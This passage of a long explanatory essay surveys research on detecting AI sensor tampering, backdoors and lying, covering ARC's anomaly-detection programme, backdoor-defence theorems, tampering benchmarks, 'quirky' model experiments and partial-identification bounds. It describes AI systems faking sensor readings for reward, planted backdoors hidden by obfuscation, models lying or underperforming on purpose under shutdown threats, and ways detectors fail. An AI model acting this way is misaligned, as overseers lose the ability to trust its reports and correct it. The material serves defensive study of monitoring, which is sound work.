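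Stronger tests, such as the Miller–Rabin test, can tell 561 from a prime. Miller–Rabin uses the fact that if n is prime and a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, the number itself must leave 1 or n − 1. When divided by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves 1, but its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, leaves 67. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 cannot be prime.

Someone who knows only the Fermat test may not be able to find a stronger one. Mathematicians had no stronger test until the 1970s, and Christiano saw no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a better one automatically. Developers therefore need two things to be true: a fast way to distinguish the mechanisms exists, and they can find it without much more effort than it took to train the AI.

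At the time of the post, Christiano knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that a fast test couldn't tell apart. This was weak evidence for the claim that no such pair exists, because the claim covers every possible calculation and nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

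If the claim is false, training an honest reporter may fail as well. Rewarding true answers about tampering achieves nothing if no fast calculation can recognise it. Christiano suggested three fallbacks:

- Developers could make the sensors so secure that falsifying them is harder than doing the task, although Christiano still found it frightening to depend on this.
- They could secure the sensors just enough that no plan would falsify them by accident. The part of the AI that proposes plans would then have to aim at tampering, and this aim might be detectable even if the predictor cannot tell the outcomes apart.
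- They could define what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, build a detector for those cases, and check separately that the AI understands its situation well enough for the detector to work.

### Is this a failure of alignment?

A commenter on the post objected that an AI that cannot tell tampering from success lacks a capability and is not misaligned. It would be like an AI that could not report some unknown kind of sensor interference because its training data contained no trace of it, and the remedy would be to supply the missing data.

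Christiano replied that an AI has no reason to choose a plan because of interference it cannot predict. The danger comes from tampering whose *success* the AI can predict with the reasoning it already has. A program that knows only the Fermat test can generate random numbers until one passes, and can find a Carmichael number this way without having any concept of one. Similarly, an AI could search through plans until it found one that it predicted would give excellent readings, then carry it out without ever representing it as tampering.

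This answers the worry about danger better than the one about terminology. Christiano accepts that some people might not call such a case an alignment failure, since the AI has no hidden knowledge to report, but the overseers would lose the diamond whatever the case is called.

The commenter and Christiano agreed that such a predictor would be bizarre. Primality has little internal structure, but a predictor of real scenes has to keep track of objects, light and cameras, which gives a detector much more to look for. Both hoped that someone could rule out such a predictor, but neither had an argument that did.

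### When a defender can detect a planted change

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, prove theorems about a related problem. A *backdoor* is a change to a function that alters its answer on a secret "trigger" input and leaves almost all its other answers alone. An AI that behaves well until it meets a rare cue resembles such a function. The paper describes a game between an attacker and a defender:

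1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f with yes-or-no answers, from a class of functions that both players know.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

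The defender can read the full description of the function it receives and test it on additional random inputs. The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already contains a backdoor and produce f* by removing it, and the defender could not know which function was the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this as the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the temperature is above a certain level" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer at any single temperature, but with two temperatures, no such rule gives yes for the lower and no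 for the higher. Rules of the form "yes if the temperature is between two limits" have a VC dimension of 2.

With d for the VC dimension, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. As the functions become more complex, the defender's chance approaches certainty if and only if ε shrinks faster than 1/d. The proof also gives explicit limits. If d is 1,000 and the change can affect at most one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. If it can affect one input in a thousand, an attacker can hold the defender to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

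The defender relearns the function from a small random sample of its answers and predicts the answer to the suspicious input. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Most samples contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the relearned versions usually agree with f. If the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger. More flexible classes require larger samples, which are more likely to include altered answers, so the result depends on d multiplied by ε.

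In general, this strategy can take exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever the class can be learned quickly. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no fast detector can do noticeably better than guessing, under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists, which is an efficient way to scramble circuits so that no fast method can distinguish the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour.

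In the proof, the attacker has a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker alters the key so that it works on every input except the trigger, hard-codes a wrong answer for the trigger, and scrambles the resulting circuit. A fast defender can't find the hard-coded answer in the scrambled circuit. It also can't tell that the answer is wrong, because it can't predict the right answer without the original key.

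The backdoor changes the circuit's output on only one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs. The VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with n, so dε is tiny and a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game. The circuit's description therefore contains enough information to detect the trigger, but no fast method can extract that information.

### Reading the mechanism directly

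Some classes of functions are easier to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to its input until it reaches a "leaf" that contains the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the tree has at most 100 leaves. The defender can flag any input that goes through 14 or more different questions to reach its leaf. Fewer than one input in 10,000 reaches any given leaf that deep, so the false-alarm rate is below 1%.

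The same rule catches the trigger at least 99% of the time if the change affects fewer than one input in 100 million. Such a small change requires a very deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, and a random trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original. This defence takes no longer than finding the tree's answer. Christiano and colleagues call it *mechanistic* because it looks at how the function reached its answer without trying the function on other inputs.

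Mechanistic defences can be harder to find for other functions. In a logical formula, checking whether any single step receives a rare combination of inputs can miss a trigger. The paper gives a formula with a backdoor in which every step receives each combination at least one time in eight. The rare event appears only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form.

These theorems apply only loosely to a deceptive AI. Its misbehaviour would arise from training, so nothing guarantees that the trigger is random. The relearning strategy may also be unreliable, since a similar learning process produced the misbehaviour. On the other hand, ordinary training is unlikely to scramble a network as thoroughly as a cryptographer could, although trained networks are still hard to read. Developers can also record the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender with the original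 key could easily detect the trigger, and a training record might provide similar help.

### Are the explanations themselves identified?

Mechanistic anomaly detection assumes that the trusted cases have a single "usual reason". Suppose the predicted footage can be explained either by the diamond's atoms staying in place or by each frame resembling the one before. Both explanations hold on every trusted night. On the night of the swap only the second holds, so a detector that used the second explanation would raise no alarm.

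Matolcsi sees the same ambiguity in an AI that behaves well in training because this will help it gain power later. When it turns on its developers, it might count as acting for a new reason or for the same reason as before. Defining the usual reason narrowly would make the betrayal detectable but cause more false alarms.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's calculations mean, have a version of this problem. A common tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, describes each pattern of activity inside a network as a combination of a few "concepts" from a long list. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) say in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that the same autoencoder can produce very different lists from the same data when it starts from different random numbers.

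They treat this as a failure of identification. In their simplest example, a network has two possible patterns of activity, u and v. In one account, concept a is present 75% of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b is present the other 25% of the time and always produces v. In another account, concepts c and d are equally common, c always produces u, and d always produces v. Both accounts imply that u and v each occur half the time. But when v occurs, a and b are equally likely under the first account, while d is certainly present under the second. The two vaults pose the same problem, with the two readings in place of u and v.

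As in econometrics, added assumptions can remove the ambiguity. Suppose each pattern of activity is a weighted sum of at most s fixed directions in the space of activity, each representing one concept. Squires and Ravikumar show that the data identify the concepts, apart from their order and scale, if any 2s of these directions are linearly independent and the data cover all the permitted combinations of concepts. If a pattern had two different descriptions, their difference would be a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out.

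Standard sparse autoencoders don't enforce this condition, though researchers can check for it afterwards. Another approach assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. With linear mixing, this assumption identifies the concepts only if at most one of them is normally distributed. Identification also fails under normality in Koopmans and Reiersol's example of two quantities measured with error.

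In 2025 Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable, and found that several circuits and algorithms could account for the same small network's behaviour. Squires and Ravikumar cite this work because the ambiguity has practical consequences. Two lists of concepts can imply different changes to the network for what is supposed to be the same adjustment, such as removing a concept. It also matters how researchers match explanations to networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), flexible matching rules could partly align a proposed algorithm even with untrained networks.

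McCormick (2026), in *Position*, discusses how the same evidence can fit different scientific mechanisms. In the nineteenth century, foul air predicted outbreaks of disease and better sanitation reduced them, so much of the everyday evidence fitted both the theory that bad air causes disease and the theory that germs do. McCormick warns that language models make this problem worse when they combine incompatible explanations into one fluent story. An AI could do the same when explaining its own calculations.

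McCormick recommends stating assumptions about the mechanism and how it produces the data, and collecting data under conditions in which the rival mechanisms differ. Researchers can run a network twice on exactly the same input and change one internal quantity the second time, but they can't rerun past events in the vault with one thing changed. Experiments on the network show what each quantity does in the calculation, but they may not show whether it represents the diamond or only the diamond's appearance.

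A detector may not need a unique explanation, however. Several explanations of the trusted nights would be harmless if they all led to the same verdict on a new plan. If some implied that a reading was normal and others did not, choosing the most convenient one would repeat the mistake of the owner who sets the masking rate to zero.

### The Center's research in 2026

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes the Center's work on mechanistic anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and the researcher doubts that anyone at the Center can say how it would work, although many colleagues still think it is possible.

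The Center is now trying to estimate a network's average behaviour by analysing its weights, without assuming that a sample of its behaviour is representative. Suppose a network with n-bit inputs outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average output of about 1. A *mechanistic* estimate that starts from an expected average of zero would rise only to 100/2ⁿ, unless something in the network's structure explained why the other outputs should also be 1. An AI that behaved well only when tested would therefore not mislead someone using this method.

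The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential benefit. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ random trials. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million trials in all. The explanations the Center wants would be input for an algorithm and could be as long and unreadable as the network itself.

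The main result so far concerns untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights, without running them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It relies on the weights being random, so it would miss the structure that training creates, and the Center has not yet extended it to trained networks.

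The Alignment Research Center plans to look for this structure as training creates it. Its overview explains that if a network's finished weights were obfuscated well enough, no fast analysis of them could reveal more than the network's behaviour does. An observer who had followed the training might still know how the network works.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, for example by training a network. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not, and gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going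 to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that the Center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

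## Experiments on detecting tampering in language models

Researchers have tried much simpler detectors on real networks, and these don't require a theory of explanations. Most look for patterns in a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing its output. To test a detector, researchers need cases where they know whether tampering occurred, so they usually plant the tampering themselves.

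### Four datasets with planted tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first benchmark for this problem. It consists of four text datasets. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer.

| Dataset | Question | Readings | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault: short Python programs | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Shine, hardness and whether the printed contents include "Diamond" | Programs built from 29 simple templates |
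| Generated stories: an AI's plans to reach a profit target | Will the money really be in the account? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transaction records | Stories in very simple English |
| Text properties: rules for rewriting a text | Does the last rule apply? | Whether the rewritten text has three features that this rule adds | Texts where no other rule imitates the last one |
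| Function correctness: solutions to programming problems | Is the solution correct? | Whether it passes each test | Solutions of at most four lines |

The *trusted set* represents situations that people understand well enough to rule out tampering, and every reading in it matches the truth. The *untrusted set* also contains *fake positives*, where every reading is positive but the true answer is no. In one vault program, for example, the robber swaps the diamond for a rock that is just as hard, and other lines rewrite the vault's code so that it reports full shine and prints "Diamond". In the programming dataset, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first one, which passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

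The detector has to distinguish fake positives from *real positives*, whose readings are all positive because the outcome is good. Its training data doesn't include the true answers for untrusted cases. For the vault, the detector gets 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 8,000 are real positives, 2,000 are fake positives, 7,000 have only negative readings and 3,000 have readings that disagree.

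Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the readings from the text, like the predictor in the SmartVault. They hoped that predicting the readings well would require the model to infer whether the diamond was there. They then tried several ways of turning the model into a detector.

### Learning from botched tampering

The method that did best on most of the datasets uses cases where sensor readings disagree. If the vault's contents register as hard but not shiny, something has probably interfered. Roger and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, to tell these cases from trusted ones. They hoped it would learn to recognise tampering in general, including tampering that fools every sensor.

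The training data do not guarantee this, because at least three rules fit them equally well.

| What the probe might detect | Trusted case (training) | Readings disagree (training) | Real positive (test) | Fake positive (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Readings that will disagree | No | Yes | No | No |
| An untrusted case | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first rule separates real positives from fake ones. The probe learns whichever rule is easiest to find in the network's activity, just as training can produce either an honest reporter or an evaluation simulator, depending on which it favours. In one variant, the stories explicitly stated whether the auditor would find inconsistencies or other signs of tampering. The probe stopped working, presumably because it had learned the second rule. Training the whole network on the same task worked much better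 there.

The other methods rest on different assumptions:

- The *dirtiness probe* learns to tell trusted positive cases from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all the readings are positive from the network's activity. It then trains a probe on trusted cases, in the hope that the remaining information concerns the diamond.
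- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the network further to predict whether all the readings are positive, but leaves out the untrusted cases in which they are. This is meant to stop the network from learning that tampering also leads to positive readings.

Two baselines train the network to predict whether all the readings are positive, one on trusted cases alone and the other on both sets.

### Scores and what they are worth

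Roger and colleagues score a detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. This is a version of the standard AUROC measure, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the vault programs, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A simpler form of exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.90, which casts doubt on the theory behind that method.

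To see what such scores would mean for the owner of Vault B, suppose the scores of real and fake positives follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. The owner sets the threshold to catch 95% of the false "safe" readings and ignores every flagged reading. Without a detector, a third of the "safe" readings are false.

| AUROC | True "safe" readings flagged by mistake | Share of remaining "safe" readings that are false |
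|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 9% |
| 0.93 | 33% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 3% |

A detector with a score of 0.93 is therefore useful if the owner can tolerate discarding a third of the good nights. The owner also has to choose a suitable threshold without knowing which readings are false. Roger and colleagues did this for the vault programs by fitting two bell curves to the unlabelled scores. They aimed to miss 5% of the fake positives and missed 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with the other.

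As a ceiling for comparison, they trained a probe on the true answers. One passage in the paper says that four methods came close to this ceiling on the vault programs, but another says that none did. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers' own summary for a web forum, says that no method came close to training on the true answers.

The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but fell far short of the ceiling, which was close to perfect. Probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. On text properties, the probe for evidence of tampering beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling. On function correctness, no method beat the baselines. The underlying models may not have worked out whether the functions were correct, since they predicted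 individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the vault's readings.

Even the good scores may not mean that the network tracks the diamond. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and other common words with random letters, the scores hardly changed. They took this as a hint that the models were mostly picking up patterns unrelated to their knowledge of the programming language. But the detectors did about as well on kinds of actions absent from their training data, so they had not just memorised particular tricks.

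When scoring the detectors, Roger and colleagues also excluded programs that tamper with a sensor while the diamond stays in the vault. An owner who wants to know whether the diamond is safe would need to handle these cases too.

### Reasons to expect tampering to leave traces

Roger and colleagues think tampering may be easier to detect than other information that an AI has and people don't, for two reasons. Failed tampering can leave conflicting readings, which the Alignment Research Center also hoped to find by leaving steps out of a plan. The second reason is the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection. Both reasons apply only when there are several readings, or one rich reading such as a video.

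Roger and colleagues describe this view as quite speculative, and their own datasets only partly have these properties. In the programming dataset, an innocent mistake can make one test fail while others pass, so disagreement between tests is not evidence of tampering. The best method did worst, relative to the ceiling or the baselines, on the two datasets without strong evidence of failed tampering. That fits the theory, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

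An AI that adapts could also remove the examples that the best method depends on. If training penalises conflicting readings, the AI will produce few of them, and most of its successful tampering will be complete. Roger and colleagues suggest writing examples of partial tampering by hand, or training a version of the AI to tamper clumsily in a safe environment. Either way, the detector would learn from tampering produced differently from the tampering it has to catch. The benchmark doesn't test this, because its cases are fixed and include no attempts to avoid the detectors.

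Few researchers used the benchmark at first. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, members of the team connected tampering detection to the larger study of how to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They argue that tampering detection is more promising than the general problem because it has extra structure.

### Models that answer like Alice or Bob

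A second line of experiments used trusted data but not multiple sensors. In 2023 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, trained "quirky" language models. These models answered as accurately as they could when a question mentioned Alice, but used an unreliable rule of thumb, which sometimes gave the right answer, when it mentioned Bob. The detector was trained only on Alice's easy questions and had to distinguish Alice's hard questions from Bob's. A simple method reached an average AUROC of 0.95.

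A detector could do well at this by noticing the name. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* (MAD stands for mechanistic anomaly detection) therefore replaced the two names with two groups of names and tested the detectors on names that had not appeared in the trusted data. Detection became harder on some tasks. With the model Mistral 7B, the best method that judged one question at a time averaged 0.87.

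That method uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far the network's activity x is from the average μ of the trusted cases:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activity, so a deviation adds more to the distance in directions where that activity varies little. If two directions are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

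A method that could also analyse the whole batch of unlabelled test questions averaged 0.94. It looks for directions in which the new cases vary unusually, and it works best when many of them are abnormal in the same way. Bob has only one rule of thumb per task, so the experiment suits this method. An owner could use it to detect small, repeated tampering, but not a single disastrous act.

The researchers also tried *attribution patching*, which estimates how much removing part of the network's calculation would change the answer. This bears more directly on why the model gave its answer. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used only the network's activity.

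### The same detectors on another model

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared Mistral with the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the detectors' average AUROC on some of the tasks, with the best result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
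| Comparing a city's population with a given number | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Naming a city's hemisphere | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Judging whether a text is positive | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

The best results somewhat overstate how well the detectors work, because choosing the best detector or network layer requires the true labels. On addition and multiplication, though, several detectors were nearly perfect without using the labels to make that choice.

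Some of Llama's low scores arose because it never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so the detectors had little to find. But it did learn to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, and detection was still poor. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. The team then gave the work a lower priority.

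All these detectors assume that an unusual way of answering changes the network's activity more than an unfamiliar but ordinary question does. The science questions show how this can fail. More than 99% of the easy questions in the trusted data had the answer "true", while more than 99% of the hard test questions had the answer "false". The hard questions therefore differed from the trusted data in an obvious way that had nothing to do with Bob. A vault's owner would face the same problem if they trained a detector on quiet nights and used it during a burglary.

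Adding more detectors of the same type did not help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those from a method based on neighbouring points and 0.99 with those from a method based on sparse autoencoders. Attribution patching was less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed. But simply combining it with the others did not improve the results.

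### Detecting lies instead of tampered readings

Much of the newer work tests whether a language model is lying, which requires experimenters to know what the model believes as well as what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separated the two by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published a study of deliberately dishonest models, 32 of them according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary by the education site DAIR.AI, reports that further training on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Asking a model in a separate conversation whether its statement was true detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. This works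 only if the model doesn't also lie in the second conversation. The models had learned to lie about particular things and apparently did not cover up those lies afterwards, but a model with a reason to protect its lies might.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, studied lies that models told under pressure, without special training. They first asked a question neutrally to learn what the model believed, then asked again while giving it a reason to lie, such as a threat to shut it down if it played chess too well. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families across 12 such settings.

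They then trained Gemma-3 models to recognise their own lies from transcripts. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and more variety in the training data did not help. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess, which also involves hiding an ability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies could hardly recognise deliberately bad performance.

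The experimenters' labels identified the lies for the detector, but each type of lie also has a typical form. For example, a model that gives in to a user's mistaken opinion changes its answer to agree with the user. In training, a detector that responds to agreement scores as well as one that responds to dishonesty, and only testing them on a new type of lie shows the difference.

The labels may be wrong. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, check them with full information, about a quarter changed. They also draw on Smith and Chughtai (2025), who argue that strategic deception is hard to tell from a reflex. A stick insect misleads observers without planning to, and a model that agrees with its user may be doing something similar. A model playing a company's spokesman might even have different beliefs while it plays the part. If so, the neutral question doesn't reveal what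 it believes when it makes the false statement.

Qwen3-235B, a large model, detected lies without being trained for the task, scoring 0.98 to 0.99 when Hopkins and colleagues asked it whether a transcript contained a lie. However, the transcript showed the pressure to lie, and the model often had the facts. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, likewise credits a judge model's success partly to using its own knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's. That substitution would not help with an AI that understands its situation better than the judge does.

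The five probes in the same contest did fairly well in single scenarios, but each tended to score honest statements as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. On such a dataset, an owner would do better to reverse the probe's verdicts, but would need true labels to know this.

### Checking that the liar believes otherwise

A planted falsehood may also not be a lie, because a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that many existing test models fail this requirement. A detector may therefore be right not to flag their false claims as lies, and if it does flag them, it may be detecting something else.

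Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie, and the models' written reasoning shows the belief that their answers hide. This gives better labels, provided the written reasoning reflects what the model believes. According to their forum post, also called *Did you lie?*, detectors that use internal activity or the probabilities of a model's answers did much worse on these models. False statements are most clearly lies in these cases, so the detectors' failure is more worrying than a low score on a model that may be confused.

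Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI did this with a version of GPT-5, which wrote a confession after each answer and earned a reward if a second model judged the confession complete and accurate. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the times it misbehaved. But the second model is imperfect, and whenever it misses well-hidden tampering, it will reward a false report of good conduct.

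### How far the signals go beyond the answers

The quirky models provide fairly direct evidence that internal activity can contain information that answers do not. On many questions, Bob's rule of thumb gives the same answer as Alice, so the answer alone cannot distinguish them. On just these questions, the method that analyses whole batches still scored 0.93 for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama. Part of this signal may come from the names in the questions, since a network could represent Bob-like names differently even when this doesn't affect how it calculates the answer.

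The strength of the signal also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested probes on models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. Probes based on little more than a model answering yes or no to "Are you doing something dangerous?" detected when these models were about to misbehave. Anthropic found that the trigger produced a very prominent signal in the networks' activity, but did not settle whether deception that arose naturally would do the same. When Johnston and colleagues adapted the method to quirky models, using common misconceptions in place of danger, the average AUROC was only 0.64.

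An owner would therefore want to know in advance whether a detector will score close to 1, as on addition, or close to 0.5, as on Llama's population questions. EleutherAI found that the distance between the network's average activity in its two modes predicted the score very well, but calculating it requires knowing which cases belong to which mode. EleutherAI also tried a substitute that needs no such labels, the overall variability of the model's outputs, but it accounted for only about 21% of the variation in that distance.

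When the detector raises no alarm, an owner without labels can't tell whether the AI is honest or the detector is failing. The owner could plant some tampering and check whether the detector finds it, but this would help only if the AI's own tampering leaves similar traces in the network.

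## Deciding on an AI's action when tampering cannot be excluded

An owner who has tried every practical check may still not know whether the AI has tampered with the sensor. The true safety rate p is then not identified, but its identified set may be narrow enough to determine what the owner should do. If the set is too wide for that, the owner needs a rule for choosing between options whose value depends on the unknown p.

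### What a limit on tampering implies

The readings alone give no lower limit on p, because any number of them could be false. In *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, Horowitz and Manski (1995) work out what we can conclude if we know that at most a share λ of the data is wrong.

Suppose the sensor shows "safe" on 90% of nights and at most 10% of its readings are corrupted. A thousand typical nights bring 900 "safe" readings and 100 "lost" ones. At worst, 100 of the "safe" readings hide a loss, so the diamond was safe on 800 nights. At best, all 100 "lost" readings are false alarms, and it was safe on all 1,000. For an observed rate r, the limits are

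r − λ ≤ p ≤ r + λ,

cut off at 0 and 1. Horowitz and Manski call this *corrupted sampling*. The errors can depend on the true state in any way.

Under *contaminated sampling*, errors occur regardless of the true state, as when a loose cable scrambles the readings on random nights. The observed rate is then r = (1 − λ)p + λs, where s is the unknown share of "safe" among the scrambled readings. Since s lies between 0 and 1,

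(r − λ)/(1 − λ) ≤ p ≤ r/(1 − λ),

which gives 89% to 100% in the example. The lower limit is higher than under corrupted sampling because the diamond is safe on most of the scrambled nights, so most false "safe" readings happen to be right.

An AI rewarded for "safe" readings has no reason to fake a loss. If tampering only hides losses and the sensor gives no false alarms, every "lost" reading is true and p cannot exceed 90%.

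| Assumption about the errors | p if at most 10% of readings are wrong | p if at most 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They can take any form | 80% to 100% | 60% to 100% |
| They are unrelated to the truth | 89% to 100% | 86% to 100% |
| They only hide losses | 80% to 90% | 60% to 90% |

The ends of the last range, 60% and 90%, are the true rates in Vault B and Vault A.

Tampering rules out the middle row, because the AI in Vault B chooses which readings to falsify, and it chooses nights when the diamond is gone. An owner who correctly assumes that at most 30% of the readings are false, but treats the false ones as random faults, will conclude that the diamond is safe on at least 86% of nights, although the true figure is 60%.

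Horowitz and Manski's 1992 working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, shows the same difference with real data. The US Census Bureau estimated that 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000 in 1989, but had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households. If the households with missing answers had the same income distribution as the others, the true figure was between 44.8% and 58.6%. Without that assumption, it was between 39.4% and 63.6%. Horowitz and Manski could take λ from the Bureau's records of missing answers, but nobody keeps such a record of an AI's tampering.

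### Limits on what a monitor misses

An owner may know more about the share of losses that a sensor misses than about the share of its readings that are false. If at most a share m of losses show as "safe", p is at least (r − m)/(1 − m).

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive limits of this kind for language models that label texts, for example as toxic or harmless. They allow the models' errors to be related in any way, because different models often learn from the same data. The true share of toxic texts could then be anything from 0 to 100%, however many models are used. Even assuming that toxic texts get at least as many "toxic" labels on average as harmless ones doesn't help. The useful information comes from measuring the models' errors on cases with known answers (calibration).

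Suppose three AI monitors unanimously report "safe" on 85% of nights, and calibration shows that they do so on at most 20% of nights when a loss occurs. The true safety rate is then at least (0.85 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 81%, even if the monitors always make the same mistakes. Recording which monitor gave which answer also helps. In Chen and colleagues' test with three models, doing this and calibrating each model separately roughly halved the width of the identified set compared with counting votes.

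The calibration cases have to resemble the cases that matter. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sorts an AI agent's tasks into 48 types and requires at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures of each type. The types that met this standard made up 21% of the tasks of interest with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. Where calibration data are missing, an evaluator can only bound the success rate. A tamperer that recognises staged losses would also make m look smaller than it is.

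### The breakdown point

We can also start from a conclusion and ask how much tampering it can withstand. Suppose the owner wants to be sure that p is above 80%. If 90% of readings are "safe", this is guaranteed as long as fewer than 10% of all readings hide a loss. This 10% is the *breakdown point*, the smallest amount of tampering at which the conclusion is no longer guaranteed. The breakdown point would be 50% if the owner could assume that errors are unrelated to the truth.

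Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, trace the idea of a breakdown point to Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, who asked in 1959 how strong an unobserved influence would have to be to explain away an apparent effect. Horowitz and Manski were the first to define it formally, but more narrowly, as the amount of error at which the limits on a quantity reach its lowest or highest possible value. Jörg Stoye later extended the concept to any claim.

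The breakdown point is identified even though p is not, because it depends only on the rate of "safe" readings and the required 80%. Longer records make its estimate more precise. After 900 "safe" readings in 1,000 nights, the owner can be 95% confident that the breakdown point is at least 8.4%. Two people who disagree about how much the AI tampers can still agree on this number, and each can compare it with the amount of tampering they consider plausible.

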